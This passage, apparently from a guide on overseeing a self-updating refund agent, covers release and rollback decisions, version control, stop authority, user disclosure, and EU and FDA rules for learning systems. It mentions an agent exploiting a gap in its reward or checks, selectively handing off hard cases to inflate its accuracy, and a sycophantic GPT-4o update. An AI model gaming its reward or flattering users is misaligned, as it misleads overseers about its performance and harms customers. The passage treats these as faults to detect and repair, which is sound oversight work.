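The third sign is easy to mistake for success. Suppose the current agent is right on 55% of the 2,000 hardest requests and 92.5% of the other 8,000, which gives the usual 85% overall. If an update made it pass all the hard requests to staff, its accuracy on the requests it decided would rise to 92.5%, even though its decisions had not improved. Handing over hard cases may still be a good idea, but the company should judge it by the combined accuracy and cost of the agent and staff.

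### Release, hold, repair or roll back

The company can agree on its response to each result before the test begins. The five-point limit here is another invented figure.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| No blocking harm, audits rule out a fall of more than five points, and disputes and undamaged returns are no worse | Release to the next larger group |
| The audit is too small to rule out such a fall, late outcomes are still missing, or experienced testers object but can't yet say why | Hold at the current share and collect more evidence |
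| The reward rises while audited decisions get worse, or auditors find the agent exploiting a gap in a check | Stop training, repair the reward, and retrain from a version that predates the exploit |
| A blocking harm occurs in live use, or audits show a fall beyond the limit | Roll back at once and investigate afterwards |

The entry about testers is included because OpenAI overruled its own testers before releasing the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. A vague objection is weak evidence that an update is bad, but it is a good reason to spend a few more days investigating. A company that releases the update without doing so is relying on its tests to measure whatever bothered the testers.

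Some results will call for two of these decisions. If a live agent is exploiting its reward, the company should restore the earlier version before repairing the reward, so that customers don't have to use the faulty agent in the meantime.

### Restoring an earlier version

The company should save each version's weights, instructions and memory together under one version number, because restoring only the weights can leave the fault in place. If the faulty version has filled the memory with notes about how much customers like refunds, the agent will still act on those notes after the company restores the old weights. Restoring the old memory too removes them, along with any correct notes written since. Staff can review the correct notes and put them back one at a time.

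The company also needs to label every trajectory with the agent's version number. If a version turns out to be faulty, the company can then exclude feedback on it from later training and find the people affected by its wrong decisions. Staff have to reopen those cases, because a rollback doesn't pay a customer whose valid claim the agent refused.

The previous version may also be flawed, as OpenAI found when it restored a model that its chief executive had already called too sycophantic. A company that keeps several past versions, along with their audit results, can make a better choice about which to restore. It should also practise restoring one, so that it discovers any missing files before an emergency.

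### Who can stop the loop, and what users should know

The person who can stop an update should not be someone whose targets depend on approval or on releasing it. One workable arrangement lets any auditor or senior support worker stop the loop without permission, but requires the person responsible for the target to approve a restart. Freezing the updates leaves the last audited version in service and causes little disruption, so people should feel free to do it on suspicion alone. Taking the agent out of service sends 10,000 requests a week to staff, so the company might reserve that for blocking harms. The company also needs automatic limits, such as a cap on refunds per hour, for times when nobody is watching.

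Customers should know that an AI agent decides their requests and that the company may use their conversations, ratings and later behaviour to change the agent. The company should also tell them whether people read the conversations, how long it keeps them, and how to opt out without losing the chance of a refund. Customers also need a way to have a person review a decision, particularly while the company is testing a new version on them. The company needn't publish the exact reward, because doing so would help people exploit it. It should track who opts out, because their absence changes the sample that the agent learns from.

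### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act directly addresses systems that continue to learn after release, but only if they are "high-risk". Article 15(4), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to prevent a system's biased outputs from affecting its later inputs or, if they can't, to make this as unlikely as possible. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

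This duty does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, and to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III fields and gives their previous start date as 2 August 2026. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside these categories, but an agent that used a similar loop to assess loans could fall within them.

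If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems that change every week, the duty to comply could therefore depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

Article 15(4) sets a goal without specifying a method or an acceptable level of risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions. Other duties may do more to make providers test regularly. Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. A provider can't meet those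 requirements for a changing agent unless it keeps measuring accuracy. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers of high-risk systems must also maintain a plan for monitoring them after release, and that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

The US approach for medical devices is much closer to a release procedure. A manufacturer would normally need new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

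- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The last requirement addresses a problem OpenAI says it may have had with GPT-4o, where changes that each looked beneficial caused harm when combined. Manufacturers should also tell users that updates may alter the device's performance, and describe the changes they make. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, it will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the device without one may be illegal.

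These details come from the December 2024 edition. The FDA's current edition, issued in August 2025, has the same three-part structure. The guidance is not binding, unlike the underlying law.

A plan of this kind allows little open-ended learning. The FDA recommends limiting it to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and those changes must keep the device within its intended use. The agency will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. Such a plan could cover retraining a scan-reading program on more scans of the same type, but changes to an agent that might learn almost anything from its users' reactions would be much harder to describe in advance.
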